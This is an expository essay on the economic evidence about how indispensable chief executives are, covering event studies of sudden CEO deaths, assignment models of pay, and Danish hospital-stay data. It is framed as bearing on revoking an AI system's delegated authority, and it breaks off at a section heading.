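# How indispensable chief executives are: the evidence, and what it implies for revoking an AI's authority

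## What it means to be indispensable, and why it is hard to measure

A chief executive (CEO) is a company's most senior manager. The board of directors, acting for the owners, appoints the chief executive, sets the pay and can end the appointment. Boards, investors and journalists often describe a particular chief executive as irreplaceable. A board that believes this will pay more, tolerate more and wait longer before it acts. Economists have long studied how often the belief is correct, and much of their evidence comes from events that remove a leader without anyone having chosen the removal, such as sudden deaths. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) traces research on share prices after such deaths back to 1985. People who delegate work and authority to AI systems now face the same question. They may have to decide whether to revoke that authority, which means taking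 it back and giving it to another system or to people.

Calling a leader indispensable implies a comparison between the firm under that leader and the same firm at the same moment, with the same products, debts and competitors, under the best successor it could actually get. The difference between the two, including the cost of the changeover, is the replacement loss. This loss is hard to measure because the leader either stays or goes, so researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes. They have to find a substitute for the other, and their methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

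How indispensable a chief executive is depends on the best successor the company could actually get. A leader who is far better than the average manager can still be easy to replace if the deputy is just as good, and an ordinary leader can be hard to replace if nobody else will take the job. The changeover also takes money and time. *Does Firing a CEO Pay Off?* (2018) reports that chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were entitled to about $22 million on average if their boards fired them. The company must also find a successor, hand over the job and wait months while the newcomer learns the business.

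### Four quantities

People who disagree about whether chief executives matter are often talking about different things:

- the spread of ability, meaning how much better the good leaders are than the less good ones;
- the value of a leader's daily attention, compared with the same person holding the post but being away from it;
- the replacement loss;
- the perceived replacement loss, which is what a board, an investor or another overseer believes the replacement loss to be.

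Leaders can differ widely in ability even when the loss from replacing one is small. Jenter and colleagues point out that if able people of every type are plentiful and firms can hire them freely, a firm whose leader dies hires someone similar and little changes. The loss can also be large when leaders differ little in general ability, for example if each knows things about a particular firm that take a successor two years to learn.

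Needing a chief executive's daily attention is different from needing that particular person. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied how firms performed when their chief executives were in hospital. The executives kept their jobs during these stays, so if profits fall, the fall measures the effect of having a leader who is absent or only partly attentive. A permanent replacement who was there every day might do the work equally well.

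The perceived replacement loss can be larger or smaller than the real one, and it is hard to measure even from a large movement in a share price. Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 amid reports about his personal conduct. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reported that the shares dropped at once. But EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) noted that they had already fallen from an October record, and investors were worried about the valuation of AI companies generally. Eleven days after the resignation, the company announced that Huang was back. Nvidia gained 31.5% in a day while the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of American shares, gained 6.51%, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026).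 One market strategist said the episode suggested he was "too big to be fired".

Researchers would start by computing an abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return they would expect from the movement of the market. Simply subtracting the market's return gives about 25 percentage points here. That figure is rough, because Nvidia is a large part of the Nasdaq and the same news lifted other technology shares. The larger difficulty is that several pieces of news arrived together. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, reported that President Trump had called for the reinstatement and that, by his account, the administration had assured the company there was no national-security concern. Investors were therefore reacting in the same session to Huang's return, a reduction in political risk and evidence of White House favour. Even if researchers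 could isolate the effect of Huang's return, it would reflect only what investors believed about him and the likely alternatives.

### The post and the person who holds it

When people call a leader indispensable, they often confuse the importance of the job with the importance of the person who holds it. Suppose a ferry company is worth $500 million under its present chief executive. Its banks will not renew their loans unless someone has authority to sign for the whole company, and the heads of its two divisions fight over every ship. A year with nobody in charge would cut the company's value to $350 million. But the deputy knows the routes and the banks, and under her the company would be worth $498 million after a handover costing $1 million.

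Having a chief executive is worth $150 million to this company, but having this one rather than a replacement is worth $3 million, or 0.6% of the company's value. An investor who says the company could not run without its chief executive is right about the role, but that is not a reason against replacing the person who holds it.

Losing an individual hurts only if the work matters and suitable replacements are either scarce or hard to hire. Jenter and colleagues set out these conditions before they look at any data, and the hospital evidence addresses only part of them. Bennedsen and colleagues found that hospital stays by other senior executives did not affect performance in the way that chief executives' stays did. This is good evidence that the top post is special, but it leaves open whether a deputy promoted to it would do the job as well.

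### Why ordinary dismissals mislead

One way to estimate the loss from replacing a leader is to compare the firm's profits before and after the change. Several studies from the 1990s and 2000s did this and found large changes in firms' performance and behaviour. Jenter and colleagues do not attribute those changes to the leaders, because companies usually change in other ways at the same time.

A chief executive's effect is hard to measure partly because firms don't choose their leaders at random. Better firms are likely to attract better chief executives, as Jenter and colleagues observe, so anyone who compares firms will credit leaders with strengths the firms already had. Boards also hire leaders to carry out particular strategies. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, give the example of a board that decides the company should grow by buying others and so recruits an executive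 inclined to expand. The new leader makes the acquisitions, but the board had already settled on the strategy and might have got much the same result from another recruit with the same inclination.

Bertrand and Schoar addressed the first of these difficulties by following individual executives from one firm to another. This let them estimate a manager fixed effect, a constant for each manager that captures what stays the same about firms' results or policies wherever that manager works. The method separates the manager's effect from lasting features of the firm, but not from the board's purpose in choosing that manager at that time. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that their results fit more than one reading.

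Luck also distorts before-and-after comparisons when a chief executive is dismissed. A firm's return on assets (profit divided by the value of its assets) might average 8% over the long run, with luck moving it up or down by as much as four points in a given year. If the board fires the chief executive after a year at 4%, the best forecast for the next year is 8%, and it would have been the same had the chief executive stayed. But anyone comparing the two years would credit the successor with a four-point improvement, and the firm would seem better off without the old leader. The error is reversed when a leader leaves for a better job after an unusually good year, because the firm's fall back to 8% then looks like harm caused by the departure.

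Luck also distorts attempts to sort leaders into good and bad by their results. The executives in Bertrand and Schoar's sample stayed a little over five years in each firm on average, which gives about five annual profit figures per person per firm. Anyone who ranks leaders on such short records will find a gap between the top and the bottom even if all the leaders are equally able. Researchers can estimate the size of this false gap with a placebo test, in which they assign leaders to the data at random and rerun the analysis. Using placebo controls, Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025) estimated in *CEOs and Firm Performance* that a chief executive better than the incumbent raises a firm's performance by 3% and a worse one lowers it by 2%. Estimating a replacement loss from these differences between better and worse leaders also requires a judgement about which kind of successor the firm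 could get.

Researchers therefore want an exogenous departure, one caused by neither the firm's performance nor the board. A sudden death comes closest, but the board still chooses the successor. Researchers are therefore comparing the dead executive with the person the firm hired, who may not have been the best one available.

### A market in which boards make no mistakes

*The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2008) and *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2007) show what the evidence would look like if every board chose perfectly. Both treat the market for chief executives as an assignment problem, in which firms differ in size, managers differ in talent, and each firm needs exactly one manager. In these models, there are no search costs, and no board keeps a leader out of loyalty or fear.

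In the main version of Gabaix and Landier's model, a manager of talent T adds C × S × T to the value of a firm of size S, where C is a constant for how strongly talent affects value. The same talent therefore adds more in a larger firm. Take two firms with sizes S₁ > S₂ and two managers with talents T₁ > T₂. Placing the better manager in the larger firm, instead of the other way round, raises the combined value of the two firms by

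C × (S₁ − S₂) × (T₁ − T₂),

which is always positive. Competition therefore sends the most talented manager to the largest firm, the second most talented to the second largest, and so on down.

Pay has to keep everyone in place. Write V(i) for a firm's value under manager i, before pay, and w(i) for that manager's pay. If i is the incumbent and j is anybody else, the arrangement is stable only when

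V(i) − w(i) ≥ V(j) − w(j).

In *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides on Terviö's model, Autor (2026) uses "sorting constraint" to mean that no firm could earn more, after paying its chief executive, by hiring a different one.

Both models assume that talent varies smoothly, which means that every manager has a practically identical substitute and nobody is indispensable, however much they earn. Gabaix and Landier fitted their model to the 500 largest American firms. They estimated that if the firm ranked 250th could have the country's best chief executive for a year at no extra salary, its market value would rise by 0.016%, or $4 million for a firm worth $25 billion, the size they used. Yet the best chief executive in the same calibration earns about 530% more than the one ranked 250th, because a tiny advantage in talent is worth a lot of money at a huge company. Terviö likewise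 concluded that differences in managerial ability are small and matter relatively little to shareholder value.

So a very large salary is weak evidence that its recipient would be hard to replace. The 0.016% figure may be too low, though. Talent in this model means the market's estimate of talent, which is based on noisy signals such as past results, and Gabaix and Landier say that true talent surely varies more. Their inference also assumes that boards choose well. They argue that if a $25 billion firm declines to pay an extra $25 million for a better leader, that leader must add less than 0.1% to the firm's value. But a board might also decline because it is reluctant to upset the incumbent.

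### Who gets the surplus

The match surplus is the difference between a firm's value under its present chief executive and its value under the next best one it could hire. For this surplus to be positive, there has to be a real gap between the two executives. Jenter and colleagues prefer a version of the model with such gaps, because share prices move a great deal after some chief executives die.

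Suppose a firm would be worth $10 billion under any of several equally good runners-up, each of whom would take the job for $10 million. Firm values are before the leader's pay, and pay means the present value of the whole contract. Under the incumbent, the firm is worth 1% more, or $10.1 billion, so the match surplus is $100 million.

How much of this the incumbent can claim depends on what other firms would pay. The next largest firm is worth $4,000 million, so an extra 1% there comes to $40 million. That firm would offer up to $40 million more than a runner-up costs, or $50 million in all. The incumbent will not accept less than that, and the current firm's owners will not pay more than $110 million, because above that they would be better off with a runner-up. Bargaining settles the pay between those two figures.

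| Incumbent's pay ($m) | Owners' value with the incumbent ($m) | Owners' value with a runner-up ($m) | Change for owners if the incumbent dies ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,050 | 9,990 | −60 |
| 80 | 10,020 | 9,990 | −30 |
| 110 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 0 |

In every row, the firm itself loses $100 million in value when the incumbent dies. The owners lose less, from $60 million down to nothing, because they also stop paying the incumbent's premium. A researcher who looked only at share prices would conclude from the bottom row that this chief executive made no difference. If the rival bidder were worth $9,900 million instead of $4,000 million, it would offer up to $109 million, and the owners' loss would be close to zero, as in the bottom row, whatever they did. Autor gives the general rule that when only one side of the market has a jump in quality, that side gets the whole surplus.

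Search and handover costs strengthen the incumbent's bargaining position. If they come to $15 million, the firm's loss from replacing the incumbent rises to $115 million, and the incumbent could demand up to $125 million before the owners would gain from a change.

The last column of the table contains no gains, and in a frictionless market it never could. Suppose the incumbent earned $130 million. The owners would hold $9,970 million, and the death would make them $20 million better off. But the runners-up were already there the day before, at the same price, and a board acting for the owners would have hired one of them then. In symbols, a death changes the owners' value by

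[V(j) − w(j)] − [V(i) − w(i)],

and the sorting constraint says that this is zero or negative. The death cannot make successors cheaper either, since it leaves firms with one candidate fewer to choose from.

Share prices rise after many chief executives' deaths. If investors judged those cases correctly, the frictionless model is wrong about those firms, and Jenter and colleagues offer two explanations. A better candidate may already have been available, or the leader may have been the right choice but been paid more than the match was worth. Both are more likely when leaders are entrenched, meaning they can stay in office even when a replacement would serve the owners better.

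### What each method estimates

| Method | Quantity it estimates |
|---|---|
| Share prices after a sudden death | Perceived replacement loss, counting only the part that falls on shareholders |
| Profits after a sudden death | Replacement loss, measured against the successor the firm actually hired |
| Profits while the chief executive is in hospital | Value of the leader's daily attention |
| Executives who change firms (manager fixed effects) | Spread of whatever managers carry with them from firm to firm |
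| Variance decomposition, which splits differences in performance among year, industry, firm and chief executive | CEO effect: the share of those differences that the model credits to who the chief executive is |
| Changes of leader with placebo controls | Difference between better and worse leaders, after allowing for chance |
| Assignment models fitted to pay and firm size | Spread of ability as the market perceives it, if boards choose well |
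| Surveys of directors and investors | Perceived replacement loss |

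## How share prices react when a chief executive dies suddenly

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn for its owners. Before a sudden death, investors assume that the present chief executive will stay for some years. Afterwards, they have to base their forecast on a successor. The change in the price is therefore an estimate of the perceived replacement loss, or at least of the part that falls on shareholders. The price also changes within days, before much else has happened to the firm.

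### How an event study works

Economists call the method an event study. The researcher first sets day 0, the first day investors could react. Jenter and colleagues use the earliest day on which the company or any news source reported the death. *What death can tell* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2014) uses the day of the death, or the next trading day if the market was closed, and finds that the news came out 0.76 trading days later on average. Because news can leak early and investors can take time to react, researchers usually measure price changes from the day before day 0 until one or more days after it.

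The next step is to choose a benchmark, which is the return the share would have earned without the news. The simplest benchmark is the whole market's return on the same day. A more elaborate one allows for some shares swinging more than the market and others less. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, estimated each share's usual relation to the market from trading between 255 and 30 days before the death, so that the death could not affect the estimate. Each day's abnormal return is the actual return minus the benchmark, and the sum of these is the cumulative abnormal return (CAR).

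Suppose a company has 20 million shares at $40 each, so it is worth $800 million, and its chief executive dies of a heart attack.

| Trading day | Share's return | Market's return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| 0 | −4.0% | +0.5% | −4.5% |
| +1 | +1.5% | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| +2 | +0.3% | −0.2% | +0.5% |
| CAR | | | −4.0% |

Shareholders have lost 4.0% of $800 million, or $32 million, relative to the market. If the company's shares usually move 1.4% for every 1% the market moves, the benchmark for the four days rises from 1.3% to 1.8%, and the loss comes to about $36 million. The choice of benchmark rarely matters much over such a short period, and Jenter and colleagues got similar results with both kinds.

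A 4% fall at a single company could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that this chief executive was worth $32 million to the owners. Jenter and colleagues found that shares in their sample moved an average of 4.0%, up or down, over four ordinary days shortly before the death. Researchers need to study many deaths so that these ordinary movements average out.

Single cases also mix different pieces of news, as Nvidia's did in November 2026. Melvin Gordon, who had run the American confectioner Tootsie Roll for 53 years, died in January 2015. *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance* (Gilroy, 2016) reports that the company's value rose by 7%, or about $140 million. The rise may reflect hopes of a takeover rather than a low opinion of Gordon. The Forward's *Melvin Gordon, Scion of Tootsie Roll Empire, Dies at 95* reported speculation that somebody would now buy the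 company, and a buyer would normally pay more than the market price. Gordon's successor was his wife, who was already chief operating officer, so investors had little reason to expect a new style of management. His death was also not a complete surprise. He was 95 and died after a brief illness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Melvin Gordon dies at 95; longtime Tootsie Roll CEO* (2015), so the previous day's share price must already have allowed for a change fairly soon.

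### Averages close to zero

Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, applied the method to 53 deaths, 33 of them of chief executives. They found little systematic effect on the average return between the death and the obituary. Later researchers mostly found the same. In six studies that Jenter and colleagues list, including the 1985 paper, the average abnormal return on the announcement day ranges from −0.74% to +0.76%. Most samples contained fewer than a hundred chief executives. Many researchers added chairmen, finance directors and other senior officers to get more cases, which probably diluted the effect.

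Etebari, Horrigan and Landwehr (1987) found in *To Be or Not To Be* that shares fell on the day of the death, but the fall seemed to last only one day. Over the following thirty days, shares gained after the deaths of chairmen and showed no clear movement after the deaths of presidents. The later gains are weaker evidence about the person who died than the first day's fall, because plenty of unrelated news can reach investors in thirty days.

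Johnson and colleagues also found that returns were more widely spread than usual around the deaths, which suggests that investors cared a good deal about some of the deaths. An average near zero therefore need not mean that chief executives are easy to replace. According to Nguyen and Nielsen, the average return in the 1985 sample was a gain of 3.5% after the deaths of founders who were chief executives and a loss of 1.16% after the deaths of other chief executives.

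The 240 deaths that Quigley and colleagues studied show how large movements can disappear in an average. Over the day of the death and the three trading days after it, 100 shares had positive CARs, averaging 5.89%, and 140 had negative ones, averaging −4.74%. The overall average is

(100 × 5.89% − 140 × 4.74%) ÷ 240 = −0.31%.

The average size of the share price movements, ignoring direction, is 5.22%. The average firm in the sample was worth $1.3 billion in 2009 dollars. For a firm of that size, a 5.22% movement is $68 million, while the average that counts gains against losses is a loss of $4 million.

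However, the second figure overstates the effect of the deaths. Share prices move every day, so the average size of the moves, ignoring whether they rose or fell, would be above zero for any sample of firms even if nobody had died. It is more useful to compare the figure with how far the same shares move when there is no such news.

### Larger movements than on ordinary days

In the May 2026 version of their study, Jenter and colleagues identified 449 chief executives of American public companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They classed 152 of the deaths as sudden, meaning there had been no sign of poor health. Half of these were heart attacks and a quarter were accidents. They left out ten suicides, because a firm's troubles might have contributed to them, and checked that the remaining firms had not been doing badly on the stock market before the death. Most of the firms were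 small, and the median firm in the sudden-death group had assets of $82 million.

Share prices were available for 145 of the sudden deaths. On the announcement day, the average abnormal return was a statistically significant −1.72%, and two-thirds of the shares did worse than the market. Part of the loss then reversed. Over the four trading days from the day before the announcement to two days after it, the average cumulative abnormal return was −1.02%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

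But shares in a tenth of the firms fell by at least 13% over those four days, and shares in another tenth rose by at least 11%. In an ordinary four-day period, the cutoffs for the same firms were a 6.1% fall and a 6.4% rise. The average movement, up or down, was 7.6% around the deaths and 4.0% in the ordinary period.

This difference probably understates how much the deaths mattered. In some firms the death pushed the price down while unrelated news pushed it up, so the two partly cancelled. If the two influences are independent, their variances add up, but the average sizes of the movements do not. On that assumption, a rough calculation from the top and bottom tenths puts the standard deviation of the death's effect alone at about 8% of the firm's market value. The calculation also assumes bell-shaped returns, but real returns have more extreme values, so only the order of magnitude is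 reliable. Jenter and colleagues add that firms tend to postpone other announcements after a death, which makes the ordinary part of the movement smaller than usual and the part due to the death larger.

### Whose deaths raise the price

The direction of the reaction depends strongly on the leader's age and on the size of the firm.

| Sudden deaths in Jenter and colleagues' sample | Average four-day CAR | Number of deaths |
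|---|---|---|
| Under 59 years old | −3.38% | 78 |
| 59 to 65 | +0.26% | 43 |
| Over 65 | +4.39% | 24 |
| Less than 8 years in office | −3.82% | 62 |
| 8 to 18 years | +0.32% | 50 |
| More than 18 years | +2.07% | 30 |
| All founders | −1.03% | 47 |
| All non-founders | −1.01% | 98 |
| Founders under 59 | −5.92% | 22 |
| Founders over 65 | +7.04% | 11 |
| Smallest third of firms | −6.68% | 46 |
| Largest third of firms | +1.64% | 45 |
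| Firms listed in the last six years | −4.02% | 53 |
| Firms listed for longer | +0.71% | 92 |

On average, share prices seem to react no differently to a founder's death than to that of any other chief executive, but the reaction varies with the founder's age. Prices fell by almost 6% when a young founder died and rose by 7% when an old one did. The 7% figure is imprecise because it comes from only eleven deaths, but the gap between young and old founders is far larger than chance would normally produce.

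Older chief executives have often been in office for a long time, so Jenter and colleagues tried to separate the effects of age and tenure. They split the sample at age 62 and at 14 years in office, and allowed for differences between the firms. When younger executives died, share prices fell by 3% to 4% however long they had served. Among older executives, the deaths of those with long service raised prices by 3.7% on average, while the deaths of those with shorter service had almost no effect (−0.5%). But prices fell by 3.3% after the deaths of older executives who had shorter service and were not founders.

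Jenter and colleagues explain this pattern by entrenchment. Many leaders become less valuable with age, but a board can remove those who have no special hold on the firm. Those still in the job at 66 after five years have mostly kept it because they are good. Founders, and people who have run the company for twenty-five years, may stay even if they are not. This explanation fits the figures well, but Jenter and colleagues arrived at it after seeing them, and some of the groups are very small. For example, only four of the founders were old with short tenure.

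Firm size and recent listing still mattered after controlling for the chief executive's age and tenure. Small or young firms may find their leaders harder to replace, and evidence from the deaths of start-up founders also suggests this. But the chief executive's age, tenure and founder status, together with the firm's size, profitability and time on the stock market, explain at most 35% of the variation in price reactions. A board that knows all of these still knows rather little about whether the share price would rise or fall if its chief executive died suddenly.

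### Reactions have grown since 1950

Quigley and colleagues tested whether investors have come to regard chief executives as more important. From 2,099 deaths of senior executives between 1950 and 2009, they selected 240 chief executives of public companies who died on the day they fell ill or had an accident, or whose deaths the press described as sudden. The average price movement, ignoring direction, rose from 3.0% in 1950–1969 to 5.2% in 1970–1989 and 7.9% in 1990–2009. After adjusting for factors such as industry, revenue and the leader's age, they estimated an increase of 0.08 percentage points a year, or nearly five points over the sixty years. For their average firm, that makes the swing in value about $65 million larger. The average that counts falls as negative barely changed, so investors had not become more favourable or more hostile to chief executives in general.

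Reactions to chief executives' deaths might have grown because shares became more volatile in general. The paper reports that the stock market has not become much more volatile in percentage terms, but an index averages out the movements of individual companies. Its figures for the deaths of chairmen who were not chief executives are a better check. Those reactions rose from 2.4% to 4.4% between the first two periods and then stayed at 4.3%. Reactions to chief executives' deaths were therefore larger by about 0.6 percentage points in the first period, 0.8 in the second and 3.6 in the third. Much of the early increase seems to have been general, and a rise specific to chief executives shows up clearly only after 1990. That later rise reflects a change in what investors believed, which might have come from leaders gaining real influence or from a growing faith in them.

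### What a price reaction mixes together

Investors who hear of a death have to estimate several things at once. If future years are not discounted, the change in the value of their shares is roughly

(nₛ − nᵢ) × T − K.

Here nᵢ is what the incumbent adds to the firm each year, net of pay, and nₛ is the same for the expected successor. T is the number of years the incumbent would otherwise have stayed, and K is how much more an unplanned handover costs than the planned one the firm would eventually have needed.

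In the earlier example of the $800 million company, the dead leader produced $10 million a year more than the likely successor will but was paid $4 million a year more, so the owners lose $6 million a year. If the leader would have stayed five more years and the unplanned handover costs an extra $6 million, the owners lose 6 × 5 + 6 = $36 million, or 4.5% of the company's value. If a leader of identical ability had been one year from retirement, they would have lost 6 × 1 + 6 = $12 million, or 1.5%.

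Some of the difference in price reactions between young and old leaders must come from how many years they had left in the job. Nguyen and Nielsen estimate that the average chief executive in their sample had about five. A short remaining tenure can shrink a loss almost to nothing, but it cannot turn it into a gain.

Investors also have to guess, in part, how good the successor will be. The median firm in Jenter and colleagues' sample took 15 days to announce a permanent successor, long after the four-day period had ended. About a third announced one within a week, and every successor in this group whom Jenter and colleagues could classify was an insider. For most firms, then, the price reaction reflects how investors rated the dead chief executive against the average quality they expected from several possible successors.

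Jenter and colleagues found no significant relation between the price reaction and either how quickly a firm named a successor or whether the successor came from outside. This does not mean that handovers do little harm, because the boards of the firms hit hardest by a death may be the ones that hurry to name somebody.

Differences in pay explained little of the price reaction. Jenter and colleagues could compare the pay of both leaders after 48 of the deaths. The median successor earned 7% more than the predecessor, and the median difference was only 0.01% of the firm's market value a year. They then assumed that each pay difference would last ten years, calculated its present value and removed it from the price reaction. The gain needed to rank in the top tenth of firms grew from 6.3% to 10.1%, whereas it should have shrunk if shareholders had mainly expected to save on salaries. They conclude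 that investors were mostly reacting to expected differences in how well the leader suited the firm.

### How much of their contribution executives keep

Share-price reactions could still miss much of a leader's value, because shareholders lose only their part of the extra value created by matching that leader with that firm. The rest went to the leader as pay. Nguyen and Nielsen tried to measure how this surplus is divided by studying 149 top executives, including 81 chief executives, who died suddenly between 1991 and 2008. The average cumulative abnormal return over three days was −1.22%, again not reliably different from zero.

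Their reasoning starts from an executive who, over the remaining years in the job, would have added D more to the firm than a replacement. Owners keep a share θ of this, and the executive gets the rest as extra pay. Therefore

- extra pay = (1 − θ) × D
- change in the owners' wealth at death = −θ × D.

Dividing the second by the first gives −θ ÷ (1 − θ), and D drops out. This ratio can therefore be estimated without knowing what any executive contributed, by measuring how much further the share price falls for each additional dollar of extra pay.

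Nguyen and Nielsen estimated extra pay by subtracting typical pay at firms of the same size and industry in the same year from each executive's pay, then multiplying the difference by the expected remaining years. For chief executives, each additional dollar of extra pay was associated with a 54-cent larger fall in the firm's value. If θ is the owners' share of the surplus, then θ ÷ (1 − θ) = 0.543, which implies that owners keep 35% and chief executives keep 65% (95% confidence interval 52% to 85%). For all 149 executives, the executives' share was 71%. Nguyen and Nielsen contrast this with the assignment models, in which Gabaix and Landier had put the chief executive's share at 2% and Terviö at about 20%.

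If the 65% figure is right, share prices understate what firms lose. A 1% fall in the owners' wealth would correspond to a 2.8% loss before deducting the chief executive's pay.

The estimate is probably too high, though. Share prices rose after 63 of the 149 deaths, or 42%, and Nguyen and Nielsen interpret this to mean that those executives had been receiving more than they contributed. A few such people can raise the average a lot. In their example, 90% of executives split the surplus equally with the owners and 10% receive twice what they add, so the average share is 65% even though almost all executives get half.

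Measurement error could also inflate the estimate of executives' share of the surplus. Extra pay is calculated partly from estimates of the replacement's pay and the remaining years, so it contains a good deal of error, and random error in an explanatory variable weakens its measured relation to the outcome. In this formula, a weaker relation means a larger share for the executive. If the measure of extra pay were completely random, the slope would be zero and the executives' estimated share would be 100%. Extra pay explains only about 10% of the variation in the reactions to chief executives' deaths, so this is a real concern.

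### Why a rise counts against the frictionless model

The frictionless model assumes that every board has already made the best choice of chief executive, so a death should never benefit shareholders. A single rise in share price after a death does not refute the model, because the share prices of a tenth of the firms in Jenter and colleagues' sample rose by more than 6% in four days when nothing had happened to their leaders. An average rise across a whole group of deaths is much harder to reconcile with the model. After the deaths of the 24 chief executives over 65, share prices rose by an average of 4.39%, which is statistically significant despite the small number of deaths.

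The large rises in share price probably occurred because investors preferred the expected successor and the board had not already replaced the chief executive. Other factors cannot easily explain these rises. Handover costs reduce any gain, and the savings on pay were too small to account for them.

The prospect of a takeover might account for some of the rises, as it probably did at Tootsie Roll, though Jenter and colleagues found little evidence that firms whose shares rose were more likely to find a buyer within three years. If a leader had been blocking a sale that would have made the owners richer, that is itself a form of entrenchment.

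### Whether investors were right

Investors could have been mistaken about the dead leaders, so Jenter and colleagues examined how the firms performed afterwards. They compared each firm with up to five others of similar size, in the same industry where possible, from the last financial year before the death to two years after it. On average, return on assets fell by 0.1 percentage points and profit margins by 0.5 points relative to the comparison firms, but neither change was statistically significant.

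As with share prices, changes in profitability varied more than usual, which the averages didn't show. Return on assets changed by 1.3 percentage points more, up or down, than at the comparison firms, and profit margins changed by 3.9 points more. The median return on assets before a sudden death was 5.6%, so an extra 1.3 points is considerable.

The authors then divided the firms into thirds according to how their shares had reacted to the death.

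| Change relative to comparison firms | Third with the worst price reactions | Third with the best price reactions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −3.2 points | +2.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Profit margin | −10.1 points | +4.4 points | 14.5 points |
| Failure rate within three years | +8.5 points | −5.7 points | 14.2 points |

Investors evidently knew something about how each death would affect profits, because share price changes within four days of the death ranked the firms in roughly the same order as later changes in profits. The price changes also predicted profits much better than the leader's age, tenure or founder status did.

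The result for profits is stronger than the one for failures, which include bankruptcies, liquidations and forced removals from the stock exchange. Only 12 of the 138 firms failed within three years, and the difference of 14.2 points just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). Other company news could also distort the test. If a company releases bad figures in the week its leader dies, its share price will fall and its later profits will be poor, regardless of how much the leader contributed. Nguyen and Nielsen therefore excluded deaths that came within a day of important company news.

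Share prices and later profits agree less well for particular kinds of firm. Small firms' shares fell by almost 7%, but two years later their profits had not declined more than those of larger firms. The damage may take longer than two years to appear, or investors may have overestimated how much small firms depended on their leaders. Profits tended to improve after the deaths of old and long-serving chief executives, as the price reactions had implied, but by too little to rule out chance. The evidence that these leaders were holding their firms back therefore comes mainly from share prices.

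The remaining 297 deaths followed an illness or some other warning of poor health, which makes them harder to interpret. For 80 of them, Jenter and colleagues found share prices and a public date for the start of the illness. The shares fell 0.97% when investors learned of the illness, which was not statistically significant, and rose a significant 2.05% when the chief executive died or resigned. Over the whole period, which averaged more than six months, the shares rose 0.96%, but so much else had affected them by then that this figure is almost uninformative. Investors seem to have been relieved when a sick chief executive finally left. Some of that relief may have had little to do with the successor's talent, since the firm was replacing a leader who could not work full-time.

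## What happens to a firm while its chief executive is in hospital

While a chief executive is in hospital, the firm keeps the same leader but gets less of that person's attention. After a chief executive dies, the firm's results depend partly on whom the board hires as a replacement and how well the handover goes.

Hospital stays are also common enough to study in large numbers. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2012), in *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, examined 76,354 annual records of Danish firms. The chief executive spent at least a day in hospital in 6.5% of them and died in only 0.2%. The paper was an early draft of *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), which covers 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012.

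### Comparing sick years with healthy years

Denmark suits this research because its public records fit together. Limited companies have to file accounts and name their chief executive, a national register lists the length and diagnosis of hospital stays, and personal identification numbers link the two. The economists could then estimate an equation of this form for each firm in each year:

return on assets = A + B × days in hospital + adjustments.

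A is a constant for each pairing of a firm and a chief executive. It captures whatever stays the same while that person runs that firm, including the leader's talent, the quality of the business and how well the two suit each other. B therefore comes from comparing a leader's sick years with the same leader's healthy years at the same firm. The 2012 draft adjusted mainly for the firm's size, the leader's age and the industry's profitability.

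A few days in hospital usually mean a much longer absence from work. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 days of work a year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay. If chief executives recover at a similar pace, a stay of that length would keep them away from the firm for about 32 extra days.

### How far profits fall

*Do CEOs Matter?* found that a chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered the firm's operating profitability by 5.8%, or 0.5 percentage points of return on assets. These figures imply a normal return of about 8.6%, so a firm with $20 million of assets would earn about $1.62 million in the year of the illness instead of $1.72 million.

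INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen teaches, reports in its summary of the study that stays of five to seven days cut profitability by 7% in the year of the illness, or about 0.6 points at the same normal return. Stays of ten days or more cut return on assets by one point, or about 12%. That is twice the estimate for a ten-day stay, probably because the estimate assumes that every day in hospital does equal damage, while the group who stayed ten days or more includes leaders who were away for much longer.

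Simple averages from the 2012 draft show where the damage begins.

| Days in hospital that year | Annual records | Average return on assets | Difference from industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71,411 | 9.4% | 0.0 points |
| 1 | 1,921 | 9.6% | +0.2 points |
| 2 to 4 | 1,441 | 9.7% | +0.3 points |
| 5 to 9 | 846 | 8.3% | −1.0 points |
| 10 to 19 | 478 | 7.7% | −1.4 points |
| 20 or more | 257 | 7.9% | −1.7 points |

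Firms evidently coped with stays of up to four days. For longer stays, the average return was 1.4 points lower than for shorter stays or none, but the median was only 0.8 points lower, so a minority of firms with heavy losses seems to account for much of the average effect. In the year after the illness, profits were still down by at least half as much as in the year of the illness. The year after that, the effect was no longer detectable.

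Hospital stays hurt investment more than profits. In the 2012 draft, a ten-day stay reduced the growth of a firm's assets by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points, or about 16%. Sales fell too. The final study also found lower investment, and a higher risk of financial distress.

Illness among other senior managers did less harm. The introduction to the 2020 article puts the effect at about half that of a chief executive's illness, although the abstract describes chief executives as unique. The 2012 draft, which covered fewer firms and used one randomly chosen senior manager per firm for this comparison, found no statistically significant effect for other senior managers. The published result suggests that a chief executive's attention matters about twice as much as a senior colleague's, and that "unique" overstates the difference.

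### Could poor results have made the leaders ill?

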